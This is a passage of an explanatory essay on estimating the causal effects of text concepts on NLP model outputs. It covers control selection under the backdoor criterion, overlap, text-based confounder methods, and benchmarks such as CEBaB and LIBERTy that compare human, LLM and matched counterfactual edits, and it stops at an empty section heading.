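Matton and colleagues propose changing several related concepts together in future work. This would reveal the combined effect of the diagnosis and the behaviour, but not their separate effects. A similar limit arose by accident in a question about a Black man and a White woman. GPT-4o had listed race and gender as separate concepts, but when asked to change race it changed both, so Matton and colleagues renamed the concept "social identities". For GPT-4o's own answers, the effect of gender was 0.51 and the effect of race and gender together was 1.24. The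 difference of 0.73 is not the effect of race, because they measure effects by how far the distribution of answers moves, and these distances do not add up across concepts. Finding the effect of race would require a version of the question that changes race alone.

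## Which concepts should be controlled for, and which should not?

After choosing the treated concept, the modeller has to decide which other concepts to hold fixed. Controlling for every available concept can remove part of the effect or create a new bias. In the example of 1,000 articles, holding the political figure fixed corrected the estimate from 0.35 to 0.20 because the figure was a confounder. If the arrows in the causal graph were different, the same step could be unnecessary or harmful.

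### The backdoor criterion

Judea Pearl's backdoor criterion is a rule for choosing controls from a causal graph. A path is a chain of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A backdoor path runs from the treated concept to the outcome and begins with an arrow into the treated concept, as in adjectives ← figure → text → score. This path can make the adjectives and the score correlated even if the adjectives have no effect on the score.

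*Causal evidence in health decision making* states the criterion informally as two conditions. The controls must block every backdoor path, and they must not include any descendant of the treatment, which is anything the treatment influences directly or indirectly. Controlling for a concept in the middle of a path usually blocks the path. The exception is a collider, which has two arrows pointing into it. A path through a collider is already blocked, and controlling for the collider opens it.

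Let T be the treated concept, Y the explained model's output and Z the set of controls. In symbols, as in *Bayesian identification of structural coefficients in causal models*, the conditions are:

1. No member of Z is a descendant of T.
2. Y ⊥ T | Z in the graph without the arrows that leave T.

The second line means that no open path connects Y and T once Z is fixed. Deleting the arrows that leave T takes the treated concept's own effect out of the graph, so any remaining connection is confounding. If Z meets both conditions, the adjustment formula gives the mean output under the do-operator:

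E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σ_z E[Y | T = t, Z = z] × P(Z = z)

The analyst finds the mean score for each value of the controls, then averages these means, weighting each by that value's share of the whole collection. The figure appears in 55% of the 1,000 articles, so the weighted average is 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.365 with positive adjectives and 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.165 without them, a difference of 0.20. CONEXP uses the same means but weights them by the figure's share within each group, which is 80% among articles with positive adjectives and 30% among the rest.

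The weights also matter when the effect differs between the two groups of articles. If positive adjectives added 0.30 to articles that name the figure and 0.10 to the others, the formula would give 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.21.

### Four possible roles for the political figure

Whether to hold the figure fixed depends on how it is connected to the adjectives and the score. In the table, every path to the score passes through the text.

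| Role of the figure | Arrows | Hold it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | adjectives ← figure → score | Yes |
| Mediator | adjectives → figure → score | Only to estimate the direct effect |
| Collider | adjectives → figure ← topic → score | No |
| Irrelevant to the model | figure → adjectives | No need |

Holding a mediator fixed blocks part of the total effect. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020) add that controlling for a variable affected by a mediator can cause the same problem. For example, the photograph printed with the article depends on the figure, so if the figure is a mediator, controlling for the photograph partly controls for the figure.

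The political figure is a collider if the editor chooses whom to feature based on both the tone and the topic. Suppose one politician appears mostly in articles that are flattering, about the economy, or both. An unflattering article about her is then probably about the economy, even if tone and topic are unrelated in the newspaper as a whole. If the model scores economic articles differently, comparing only articles about her mixes the effect of the topic into the estimated effect of the adjectives. Holding the topic fixed as well would block the path again.

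In the last row, the figure influences the adjectives, but the model doesn't respond to the figure's name or to anything else that comes with it. Controlling for the figure then causes no bias, but Cinelli and colleagues warn that such controls can make the estimate less precise, because the treated concept varies less once they are fixed. With the proportions in the 1,000 articles, a linear regression that includes the figure would need about 34% more articles to be as precise as one without it. If there were also a hidden confounder unrelated to the figure, the bias it causes would grow by the same 34%, for example from 0.06 to 0.08.

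Controlling for a concept that influences the score but not the adjectives isn't necessary, but it removes some of the variation in the scores and can make the estimate more precise.

### Selecting texts can create an association

An analyst can accidentally hold a collider fixed by choosing which texts to include. Suppose that positive adjectives and the figure are unrelated, with 250 articles in each of the four groups, and that the model still adds 0.20 for the adjectives and 0.30 for the figure. CONEXP for the adjectives is then correctly 0.20. Now suppose the analyst downloads only the articles on the newspaper's most-read list, and that readers like both flattering articles and articles about this figure.

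| Articles | Published | On the most-read list |
|---|---|---|
| Positive adjectives, figure named | 250 | 200 |
| Positive adjectives, figure not named | 250 | 200 |
| No positive adjectives, figure named | 250 | 200 |
| No positive adjectives, figure not named | 250 | 50 |

On the list, the figure appears in 50% of the articles with positive adjectives and in 80% of those without. Articles without positive adjectives needed something else to make the list, usually the figure. The mean scores are 0.35 with positive adjectives and 0.24 without, so CONEXP falls to 0.11, barely half the true effect. The selection created this association between the adjectives and the figure, and downloading more articles from the same list would not remove it.

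Holding the figure fixed brings the estimate back to 0.20, although the figure is not a confounder in the newspaper as a whole. Cinelli and colleagues describe a similar case in which an otherwise neutral control helps because it blocks a path that the selection opened. Analysts can notice that the control is needed only if they know how the texts were chosen. Collections of popular posts, prize-winning essays or reviews voted helpful could have this problem.

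### The doctor's recommendation

Concepts in medical text often cause one another. Feder and colleagues imagine a classifier that reads a clinical note and decides whether a hospital should release the patient. They draw two possible causal graphs. In the first, anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts all influence the doctor's recommendation, which then generates the note. In the second, only depression influences the recommendation.

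In the first graph, an analyst can estimate the total effect of depression. Without the depression, the doctor could still base a recommendation on the patient's anxiety or suicidal thoughts. If the three conditions tend to occur together because of a common cause, the analyst should control for anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The analyst should not control for the recommendation, because it is a mediator. If it is the only route from the patient's condition to the note, holding it fixed would leave depression with no effect on the note.

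The effect of the recommendation is harder to define. Feder and colleagues point out that a note with the recommendation removed would have to be blank, whatever the patient's condition, because only the recommendation generates text in the graph. The classifier would return some output for a blank page, but nobody could interpret the difference as the effect of a recommendation. Switching the recommendation from keeping the patient to releasing her is easier to imagine, since the doctor would still write a note.

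For the second graph, Feder and colleagues conclude that one can estimate neither effect, because removing the depression leaves no other condition to determine what the doctor would have recommended. This seems too pessimistic for the total effect of depression. If the collection includes notes on patients without depression, the analyst can look up what doctors recommended for them. No arrow points into depression in this graph, so there is no backdoor path and a plain difference of means would be correct.

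Depression may still be impossible to separate from the recommendation. If doctors recommend the same thing for every depressed patient, no note describes a depressed patient with a different recommendation. Feder and colleagues describe such a note as impossible to imagine.

Neither graph fits the sample note in the paper's appendix very well. The note, a fictitious nursing report on a patient called Julie, describes her sadness, poor appetite, fidgeting, unsteady gait and blood pressure. It contains hardly any recommendations, so most of the text would remain without them. A more realistic graph would give each condition its own arrow to the note. Depression would then confound the effect of the recommendation, because it would affect both the recommendation and the rest of the note. To estimate the recommendation's effect, an analyst would have to control for the patient's conditions.

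### When the graph is uncertain

Few modellers can specify a full causal graph with confidence. *Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) compares rules that require less knowledge of the graph. The pre-treatment rule is to control for every variable that comes before the treatment. The common-cause rule is to control only for variables that influence both the treatment and the outcome.

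As a compromise, VanderWeele proposes controlling for every pre-treatment variable that influences the treatment, the outcome or both. He cites a general result that if any set of the measured variables is enough to remove the confounding, the set chosen by this rule is enough too. However, he recommends leaving out known instruments, which are variables that influence the treatment and are connected to the outcome only through it. He also recommends including proxies for an unmeasured common cause, although a proxy will not always reduce the bias.

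The table applies the three rules to some candidate controls for the effect of adjectives.

| Candidate | Assumed role | Pre-treatment rule | Common-cause rule | VanderWeele's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political figure | Influences the adjectives and the score | Control | Control | Control |
| Topic | Influences only the score | Control | Leave out | Control |
| Style guide that discourages adjectives | Influences only the adjectives | Control | Leave out | Leave out |
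| Newspaper's name | Proxy for its political line, which nobody measured | Control | Leave out | Control |
| Number of reader comments | Follows from the text | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |

The pre-treatment rule includes the style guide, and controlling for it could amplify the bias from a hidden confounder. The rule can also include a pre-treatment collider, which introduces bias when the concepts that cause it are unmeasured. The common-cause rule leaves out the newspaper's name, which is the only available proxy for the newspaper's political line. VanderWeele's rule works best here, but *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, which recommends it, warns that the chosen set may still leave some confounding.

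The most important doubt in the news example is whether the figure influences the adjectives or the adjectives influence the figure. None of these three rules can settle it, because they all require the modeller to know which comes first. VanderWeele discusses the same difficulty with exercise and body weight. Being overweight can make exercise harder, and exercise can reduce weight, so researchers who measure both at once cannot tell whether weight is a confounder or a mediator. He suggests using a measurement of weight from before the exercise. A finished article contains no such earlier measurement, but a newspaper's commissioning records might.

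Statistical screening does not help either. Researchers often keep a control if it changes the estimate by more than 10%. Controlling for the figure lowers the estimate by 43%, from 0.35 to 0.20, whether the figure is a confounder or a mediator, so this rule keeps it in both cases.

The choice is easier when the analyst wants the direct effect, because the figure should then be held fixed in either case. Under Feder and colleagues' assumptions, the analyst could also control for every other concept that generates the text. The remaining wording would be unrelated to the adjectives, so no path could bias the estimate. This requires a complete list of concepts and enough texts to compare at each combination of their values.

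### Why not control for the whole text?

Controlling for the whole text is not a valid way to avoid choosing controls, even though the text contains every concept the model could respond to. The text is a descendant of the treated concept, so controlling for it violates the first condition of the backdoor criterion. It also leaves nothing to compare, because fixing the text also fixes the treated concept.

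The adjustment formula requires overlap, which means that texts with and without the treated concept exist at every combination of the control concepts:

0 < P(T = 1 | Z = z) < 1 for every z that occurs

This probability is called the propensity score. In the 1,000 articles, it is 0.73 when the figure is named and 0.22 when it is not, so both groups contain articles with and without positive adjectives. If Z is the full text, the propensity score is always 0 or 1. For an article with positive adjectives, the formula would require the mean score of articles with the same words but no positive adjectives, and no such articles can exist.

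Overlap can also fail gradually as control concepts are added. Ten control concepts that are each present or absent have 1,024 combinations, more than there are articles in the example. Encoding the text as a list of numbers does not help if the encoding is good, because one can predict the treated concept from it almost perfectly. Feldman and colleagues note that a detailed encoding destroys the overlap, but a crude one can leave out confounders.

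Two recent papers try to restore the overlap while keeping the confounders. Both study real-world outcomes, such as a patient's return to intensive care, rather than the output of a model being explained. But an analyst who explains a model by comparing existing texts must also find comparable texts with and without the treated concept.

### Keeping only some of the words

Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, treat text as a source of confounders. Their example is whether intravenous fluids help patients with sepsis. Doctors' notes record signs of severity that influence both the treatment and the outcome, but they also contain thousands of irrelevant words. Among so many words, a model can find some that happen to predict who received fluids, which pushes its estimated propensity scores towards 0 or 1 even when the real probabilities are moderate.

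These extreme scores are a problem for inverse probability weighting, which weights each patient by 1 divided by the estimated probability of the treatment they received. A patient with a probability of 0.01 counts as much as 100 patients with a probability of 1.

Zhang and Cai's method, CATR, learns to select a small set of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the treatment and the outcome from those tokens alone. One training penalty discourages it from keeping too many tokens, and another discourages it from discarding confounders. Under Zhang and Cai's assumptions, if the selected tokens contain all the confounding information, the errors in predicting the treatment should be independent of the errors in predicting the outcome. Dependent errors therefore show that some confounding information is missing, but some may be missing even when the errors are independent.

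The test of CATR used real intensive care notes, with treatments and outcomes simulated from whether a note contained words such as "sepsis" or "shock", so the true effect was known. DragonNet and CausalBERT, two earlier methods, used the full text. The table gives the average size of the error over 200 simulations. Outcome regression uses only predicted outcomes, while the combined method also uses weights.

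| Method | Propensity scores below 0.03 or above 0.97 | Error with weighting | Error with combined method | Error with outcome regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DragonNet | 28.9% | 1.19 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| CausalBERT | 31.0% | 1.39 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| CATR | 10.7% | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Selecting tokens reduced the number of extreme scores by almost two thirds and improved both estimates that use weights. It did not improve outcome regression, which had the smallest errors for all three methods. But the 95% confidence intervals from CATR's outcome regression contained the true effect in only 10% of simulations, compared with 90% for its combined method. Without the penalty for dependent errors, the share of extreme scores rose to 17.4%, so this penalty also helped reduce them.

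Zhang and Cai also applied CATR to the patients' real treatments and readmissions, adding 42 variables from their medical records. The share of extreme scores fell from 20.4% to zero. The combined method estimated that fluids lowered readmission by 2.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so the data are compatible with no effect. The true effect is unknown, so the more stable weights do not show that the estimate is right.

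The simulation favoured CATR because all the confounding came from a few keywords. A political figure may be harder to capture with a few keywords, because an article contains many clues to who it is about besides the name.

### Removing the treatment from the controls

Feldman and colleagues study text as the treatment. They use an LLM to write replies to political adverts, online comments and speeches at council meetings, and strengthen a chosen feature of its internal activity as it writes. In one example, a resident asks the council to ban leaf blowers, and the chosen feature is associated with insults. The reply supports the ban when the feature is not strengthened, politely asks for a compromise at a moderate setting, and attacks the resident at a high setting. The position on the ban changes along with the insults, so simply comparing readers' reactions would mix the effects of the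 two.

To control for such side effects, they use an encoding of each reply after removing information about the treatment. For each number xⱼ in the encoding, they predict its value from the treatment T and keep the remainder:

x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − predicted value of xⱼ given T

This is called residualization. A simpler version drops the encoding's first principal component, the direction in which the replies vary most, because that component tends to contain much of the information about the treatment.

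Feldman and colleagues generated 607,500 replies from 300 texts in each of three datasets, varying each feature across 25 strengths. They compared the fifth of replies with the highest measured intensity of the feature to the fifth with the lowest. They simulated the outcomes with a true average effect of 5. Controlling for the full encoding gave an average error between 3.9 and 4.3, depending on the LLM. Residualization reduced this to between 1.2 and 1.6, and dropping the first component reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.2.

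These results exclude features that responded poorly to the strengthening or made the replies incoherent. For the excluded features in one LLM, Qwen 2.5 7B, the average error was 379 after residualization, 1.8 with the full encoding, and 0.8 with the first component dropped. The simulation also favours the method because Feldman and colleagues generated the outcomes from the residualized encodings, so whatever residualization discarded could affect the outcome only through the treatment.

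With existing articles, the part that residualization discards can be what the analyst needs to control for. Suppose the encoding of each of the 1,000 articles is a single number, 1 if the article names the figure and 0 if not. Its mean is 0.80 in articles with positive adjectives and 0.30 in those without. Residualization subtracts each group's mean, so the remainder averages zero in both groups. A linear regression of the score on the adjectives and this remainder gives an effect of 0.35, the same as with no control, because residualization has removed the difference between the groups that made the figure a confounder.

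Feldman and colleagues reduce this danger by keeping only starting texts that produced replies in both the top and bottom fifths, and by weighting the replies so that each starting text counts equally in both groups. Differences between the starting texts therefore cannot confound the comparison, and the remaining concern is what else changed when they strengthened the feature. An analyst working from published articles does not have matched versions like these.

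## Does rewriting the text remove the need to choose controls?

When two versions of an article differ only in their adjectives, the difference between the model's two outputs is the effect of the adjectives. The political figure, the topic and the length are the same in both versions, so they cannot contribute to the difference. The analyst therefore doesn't need an adjustment formula or labels for the control concepts. In the example of 1,000 articles, rewriting the adjectives changes each score by 0.20, no matter how often the figure appears alongside positive adjectives.

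The difficulty is that someone has to write the second version without changing anything else. Suppose the figure is now the treated concept, and an editor rewrites the 450 articles that do not name the figure so that they do. The model adds 0.30 for the figure and 0.20 for positive adjectives, so a perfect edit would raise each score by 0.30. But an editor who is used to how the newspaper covers this figure may also make the tone more flattering. If the share of these articles with positive adjectives rises from 22% to 73%, as in the articles that already name the figure, the mean score rises by:

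0.30 + 0.20 × (0.73 − 0.22) = 0.40

This is exactly CONEXP for the figure, so the rewriting has achieved nothing. More generally, if the model adds up the contributions of the concepts, and an edit shifts each other concept j by δⱼ on average, then:

estimated effect = direct effect + Σⱼ βⱼδⱼ

where βⱼ is the weight the model gives to concept j. Comparing published articles produces an error of the same form, but there the shifts come from the people who wrote the articles. In an edit they come from the editor, whom the analyst can instruct and check.

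### Edits by people

Abraham and colleagues built their benchmark, CEBaB, from 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite a review by changing the food, service, ambiance or noise and keeping everything else the same. The worker had to make that aspect good, make it bad or hide the diner's opinion of it. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each aspect of every text as positive, negative or impossible to tell, and five gave the whole text a star rating.

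In the causal graph for these reviews, the four aspects share a common cause, the diner's experience, and have no arrows between them. The common cause confounds the aspects in published reviews, because a good restaurant is often good in several ways at once. The assumption that no aspect affects another is more doubtful, since a noisy room can spoil the ambiance. If it does, an edit that changes the noise but not the ambiance measures only the direct effect of the noise.

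The edits let Abraham and colleagues compare each aspect's effect on a BERT classifier with its effect on human ratings.

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in human rating (stars) | Change in BERT's prediction (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The classifier responds to food and noise about as strongly as people do, but its response to service is 45% larger.

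Most analysts have no edited versions of their texts and have to estimate these effects some other way. Abraham and colleagues therefore use the edits mainly to grade explanation methods that work from the original reviews. Their measure is the ICaCE-Error:

ICaCE-Error = average of Dist(observed change, predicted change) over all edited pairs

The observed change is the difference between the model's outputs on the two texts, with one number for each star rating. Dist is one of three distances. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the observed and predicted changes, cosine distance compares only their directions, and norm difference compares only their sizes. Suppose an edit moves 0.4 of the probability from one star to five stars. A method that predicts a move of 0.2 has a cosine distance of 0, because the direction is right, and an L2 distance and norm difference of 0.28.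 A method that predicts a move of 0.4 in the opposite direction has a norm difference of 0, but a cosine distance of 2 and an L2 distance of 1.13.

### Did controlling for confounders help?

According to Abraham and colleagues, only two of the methods they tested, CausaLM and S-Learner, control for confounders. CausaLM removes the treated concept from the model's encoding while preserving a control concept. S-Learner fits a regression that predicts the explained model's output from the labels of all the concepts, then estimates an effect by changing the treated concept's label and keeping the others fixed. In the example of 1,000 articles, a linear regression would learn weights of 0.20 for the adjectives and 0.30 for the figure, so changing only the adjective label would give the correct effect of 0.20.

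A simple baseline, Approx, uses an existing review in place of the edited one. If the task is to make the service good in a review with good food and an unknown noise level, Approx picks another review that has good service and the same labels for food, noise and ambiance. The estimate is the difference between the model's outputs on the two reviews. The table gives the errors for a BERT classifier that predicts one to five stars.

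| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP (removes the concept from the encoding, without controls) | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP (divides the credit for a prediction among concepts) | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

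Only S-Learner and INLP beat Approx on any of the three distances. CausaLM did worse than CONEXP on all three, even though CONEXP controls for nothing. Abraham and colleagues repeated the test with four explained models and three rating scales. S-Learner's L2 error was lower than CONEXP's in all 12 combinations. CausaLM's was lower than CONEXP's only for the LSTM, where its cosine distance was 1.00, no better than guessing.

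I would not conclude from this that preserving a control concept is useless. CausaLM can only remove a concept, so its estimate is the same whether the edit turned bad service into good service or hid it. S-Learner, CONEXP and Approx all use the direction of the change. CausaLM also controlled for only the concept most correlated with the treated one, while S-Learner included all of them.

I think Approx also controls for confounders, although Abraham and colleagues do not count it among the methods that do. It compares only reviews with the same labels for the other three aspects, much as an analyst compares articles that name the same figure. If it ignored those labels and picked any review with good service, its average estimate would be the same as CONEXP's. So the two most consistent methods in the table are the ones that hold all the other labelled concepts fixed.

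### What the human edits changed by accident

Abraham and colleagues checked the edits, and for 99% of them, a majority of the five workers gave the edited aspect the intended label. The researchers also required the other three aspects to have the same labels in any two versions of a review they compared. These checks cannot detect changes to anything other than the four aspects.

One review reads "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." To make the noise negative, a worker changed it to say that this is an extremely loud restaurant, and the majority rating fell from three stars to one. The edit also removed the mention of the hotel, so the change in rating may partly reflect readers' opinions about hotel restaurants. In another case, workers edited the same review in two ways, once to make the ambiance negative and once to hide it. The negative version reads "We hated our afternoon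 at Shorebreak!" and received one star. The version meant to hide the ambiance replaced "hated" with "loved" and received five stars, a difference of four. On average, hiding a negative opinion of the ambiance raised the rating by 0.91 stars.

Changing one aspect often meant rewriting much of the review. Abraham and colleagues found that the share of characters changed in each edit clustered around 28% and 77%. They also tested whether a classifier could recognise who had written a text, because rewriting could also introduce a worker's personal writing habits. For the ten workers with the most texts, the classifier was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This suggests that individual habits left little trace, but the test could not detect habits that all the workers shared.

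For 176 edits, two workers received the same review and the same goal. The star ratings of their versions usually differed by no more than one. The ICaCE averages over possible wordings of the altered review, but CEBaB usually has only one wording. Even a method that predicted this average perfectly would therefore have some ICaCE-Error.

### Edits by a language model

Gat and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers with an LLM. They first apply the backdoor criterion to the causal graph to find the confounders, then prompt the LLM to change the treated concept and keep those confounders fixed. They keep mediators fixed only if the analyst wants the direct effect, as in the example of the patient with a cough. So the analyst still has to choose the controls, but now does so when writing the prompt.

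Their second approach, matching, is a more refined version of Approx. It searches a collection of existing texts for the one most similar to the original that already has the new value of the treated concept. To measure similarity, they trained an encoder on four kinds of text. For a review with excellent lobster and decor but a rude waiter, where the treated concept is service, these are:

| Kind of text | Example | Desired similarity |
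|---|---|---|
| Correct edit | The same review with a friendly waiter | Highest |
| Valid match | Another review with a cosy atmosphere, great pizza and good service | Second |
| Wrong edit | The same review with the decor removed and the waiter still rude | Third |
| Invalid match | An unrelated review of a loud, expensive place with bland food | Lowest |

The encoder learns to rank a differently worded review with the right concepts above a nearly identical one with the wrong concepts. The causal graph is needed here too, because it determines which concepts a valid match must share with the original.

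They tested both approaches on CEBaB, with five explained models and 24 changes to the four aspects. The table gives the average of the three distances, both with one edited or matched text per review and with the mean of ten.

| Method | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three worked examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
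| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity score matching | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The error of the LLM's edits was only slightly more than half that of the best matching method. Propensity score matching, which pairs reviews with a similar estimated probability of having the new value, did worse than choosing at random. This is probably because controlling for the whole text causes a lack of overlap, and estimated probabilities close to 0 or 1 carry little information about the other concepts.

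Matching is still attractive because it is up to 1,000 times faster than generating a new text. Its main limitation is that the collection it searches may not contain a good counterfactual text. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to that collection, the error of their matching method fell to 0.09, which indicates that the encoder could identify a good counterfactual when one was available.

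Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, use a second model, the proxy, instead of an edited text. Gat and colleagues say the proxy mimics how the explained model would respond to the counterfactual text. They consider the method effective, but it requires a new proxy for every explained model, whereas the same edited text can be used with any number of models.

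### What the theorem guarantees

Gat and colleagues prove, in the same theorem that covers methods using only observed data, that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always rank changes in the order of their causal effects. They call this property order-faithfulness.

The proof works by showing that the model's expected output on an approximate counterfactual equals its expected output under the do-operator. Individual edits can therefore be wrong as long as their errors cancel out, but side effects that go in one direction do not cancel. In the example at the start of this section, the editor who made the tone more flattering estimated the figure's effect as 0.40 instead of 0.30. If an economic topic had a true effect of 0.35 and the editor could change it cleanly, the explanation would rank the figure above the topic, even though the topic has the larger effect.

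Averaging over ten edits does not solve this either, because all ten can share the same side effect. When the prompt included worked examples, averaging reduced the error of ChatGPT's edits only from 0.30 to 0.28.

The comparison on CEBaB has another weakness. People wrote the reference edits by making the smallest change that seemed sufficient, and an LLM with similar instructions does much the same. If both tend to make the same accidental changes, the LLM's edits will score well even if they are wrong. The small T5 model, which was trained directly on human edits, scored best.

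Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark from tweets on subjects such as feminism and climate change, and had GPT-4 write the reference edits. One tweet is in the voice of a teenage girl and opens with "OMG, like". When they asked GPT-4 to make the writer a farmer, the new version opened with "Gosh" and placed the incident in the fields. The writer's age was supposed to stay the same, but I doubt most readers would still guess she was a teenager. The benchmark counts any resulting change in the output of the model being explained as an effect of her job.

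### Texts from a known graph

Toker and colleagues avoid human edits in LIBERTy, a benchmark from January 2026. They specify the causal graph themselves, with an equation for every concept, and have GPT-4o turn the resulting values into a text. The three collections are interviews with nurses about workplace violence, medical forum posts, and personal statements by job applicants. The texts average more than 300 words.

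The method for creating a counterfactual text keeps all the random terms from the original, sets one concept to a new value and recalculates every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes the new text. It receives the same template and facts about the person as before, and it always chooses the most likely next word, so chance cannot make the two texts differ.

For the nurses, one equation is:

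years of experience = round(0.8 × age + ε)

Age and experience each have three levels, coded 0 to 2, and ε is the random term. A young nurse with age 0 and ε = 0.1 has experience round(0.1) = 0, the lowest level. If her age becomes 2, her experience becomes round(1.7) = 2, the highest. Her licence and seniority have their own equations, which also include age. The table shows the calculations for all of them with one possible set of random terms and the terms for gender and race at zero.

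| Concept | Original nurse | Only the age changed | Age change propagated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24–32 | 46–55 | 46–55 |
| Years of experience | 4–9 | 4–9 | 20–25 |
| Licence | Practical nurse | Practical nurse | Registered nurse |
| Seniority | General staff | General staff | Middle management |
| Violence at work | Physical | Verbal | None |

The last row comes from the equation for violence, so it is what a model would predict if it had learned the equations perfectly. Changing only her age gives the direct effect (middle column), while propagating the change gives the total effect (last column). Both are correct, but an auditor who suspects that a model discriminates by age would normally want the direct effect, while a hospital that wants to know how the model's predictions would differ for an older workforce needs the total effect.

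### Why the edits did worse here

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen 2.5 on the generated texts, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. For the edits, they prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to keep the confounders fixed and let the mediators change in response. The error in the table is the average of the same three distances as before. Order-faithfulness is how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on the probability of a label, so higher is better.

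| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the explained model's task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, pre-trained DeBERTa encoder without further training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (removes the concept from the encoding; medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

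This reverses the result on CEBaB. Every matching method beat the LLM's edits, which ranked pairs of changes about as well as chance. Toker and colleagues explain that the edits reflect an LLM's assumptions about how concepts are related, rather than the equations that generated the dataset's texts, including the matched ones.

The difference between direct and total effects cannot be the whole explanation. Approx holds all other concepts fixed, including the mediators, so it estimates a direct effect. Its estimates still came closer to the total effect than those from edits that let the mediators change.

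A comparison of four prompts on the job applications supports the same conclusion. In Toker and colleagues' averages, the prompt that fixes every other concept did better than the one that fixes the confounders and mentions the mediators, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54. They nevertheless describe the second prompt as the best and used it in their main experiments. Letting Gemini decide how the mediators should respond apparently did more harm than good. A newer LLM might guess better, but it could not infer from one text how strongly age influences seniority in the process that produced that text.

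Another possible reason is that the reference texts contain side effects too. In one pair of interviews, the original nurse is a man called James who works in psychiatry. The counterfactual changes the nurse's gender and moves the nurse to intensive care, but it also drops the name, so the interviewer's greeting no longer includes it. Toker and colleagues count GPT-4o as part of the process that generates the texts, so any such change is part of the effect by definition. An edit that kept everything else word for word would then score lower because it lacked these changes.

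The best matching method also uses a DeBERTa encoder trained to predict the same label as the explained models, an advantage that may not carry over to other models. Its error was 0.16 when the explained model was itself a DeBERTa. For GPT-4o it was 0.48, not much better than the 0.52 from matching on concept probabilities.

Matching becomes harder as the graph grows. The seven concepts that describe a nurse have 3,456 possible combinations of values, and the explanation methods had 500 texts to match from. Often there is no exact match, so Approx uses a text with the wrong value for one concept. If that concept is a confounder, the estimate is again partly confounded.

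The errors can matter in an audit. When GPT-4o screened job applications, the three most influential concepts were work experience, education and race. The LLM's edits and the best matching method both identified work experience and education, but neither ranked race in the top three.

### Checking an edit for side effects

Other recent studies have found side effects. When Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o in 2025 to change a person's race, it also changed the person's gender. In 2026 experiments by Feldman and colleagues, making a reply more insulting also changed its position on a ban on leaf blowers. Someone found these changes by comparing the versions, which takes a long time for thousands of texts.

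Gat and colleagues automated the comparison when preparing their encoder's training texts. They trained a classifier for each aspect of a restaurant review, ran it on ChatGPT's edits, and discarded any edit that changed a concept meant to stay fixed. To test the filter, they added some wrong edits to the possible matches. The L2 error was 0.70 for the encoder trained on filtered edits and 0.77 for the one trained without the filter.

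Such classifiers also make mistakes. Abraham and colleagues trained similar ones on the same reviews, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A classifier can also rely on the correlations that the analyst wants to remove. If articles about one politician are usually about immigration, a topic classifier may treat the politician's name as a sign of that topic. Swapping the name would then change the predicted topic even if the rest of the article stayed the same, and the filter would discard a valid edit.

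People can check the texts instead. Toker and colleagues asked annotators whether each pair of texts could have come from the same person in a parallel world where one concept was different. The average score was 4.4 out of 5, but only 4.1 for the job applications. In the applications, annotators could find or infer only 85% of the concept values that GPT-4o was supposed to include. If a value is missing from both versions, changing it may have no effect on the explained model because the text doesn't reflect the change.

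Checking an edit requires a list of the concepts it should have left unchanged. If the edit replaces one politician with another, the list should include at least the topic, the tone and the other people in the article. The analyst gets this list from the causal graph, just as they would get the controls for a comparison of published articles.

Discarding the edits that fail the check can also change which texts the estimate describes. A profile of a politician's career is hard to rewrite about someone else without changing its topics, while a short report of a vote may need only a new name. If most of the profiles fail, the average comes mainly from the short reports. The explained model may respond to the politician differently in a profile, which includes much more of the person's history.

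## What does a hidden confounder do to the estimate?

A hidden confounder is an unmeasured common cause of the treated concept and the model's output. In the example of 1,000 articles, holding the political figure fixed corrected the estimated effect of positive adjectives from 0.35 to 0.20, but only because the figure was the sole confounder. In real data, the author's opinions and the newspaper's political line can also be confounders, and articles are rarely labeled for either. The size of the resulting bias depends on the causal path from the hidden confounder to the text.

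### Routes from the hidden cause to the score

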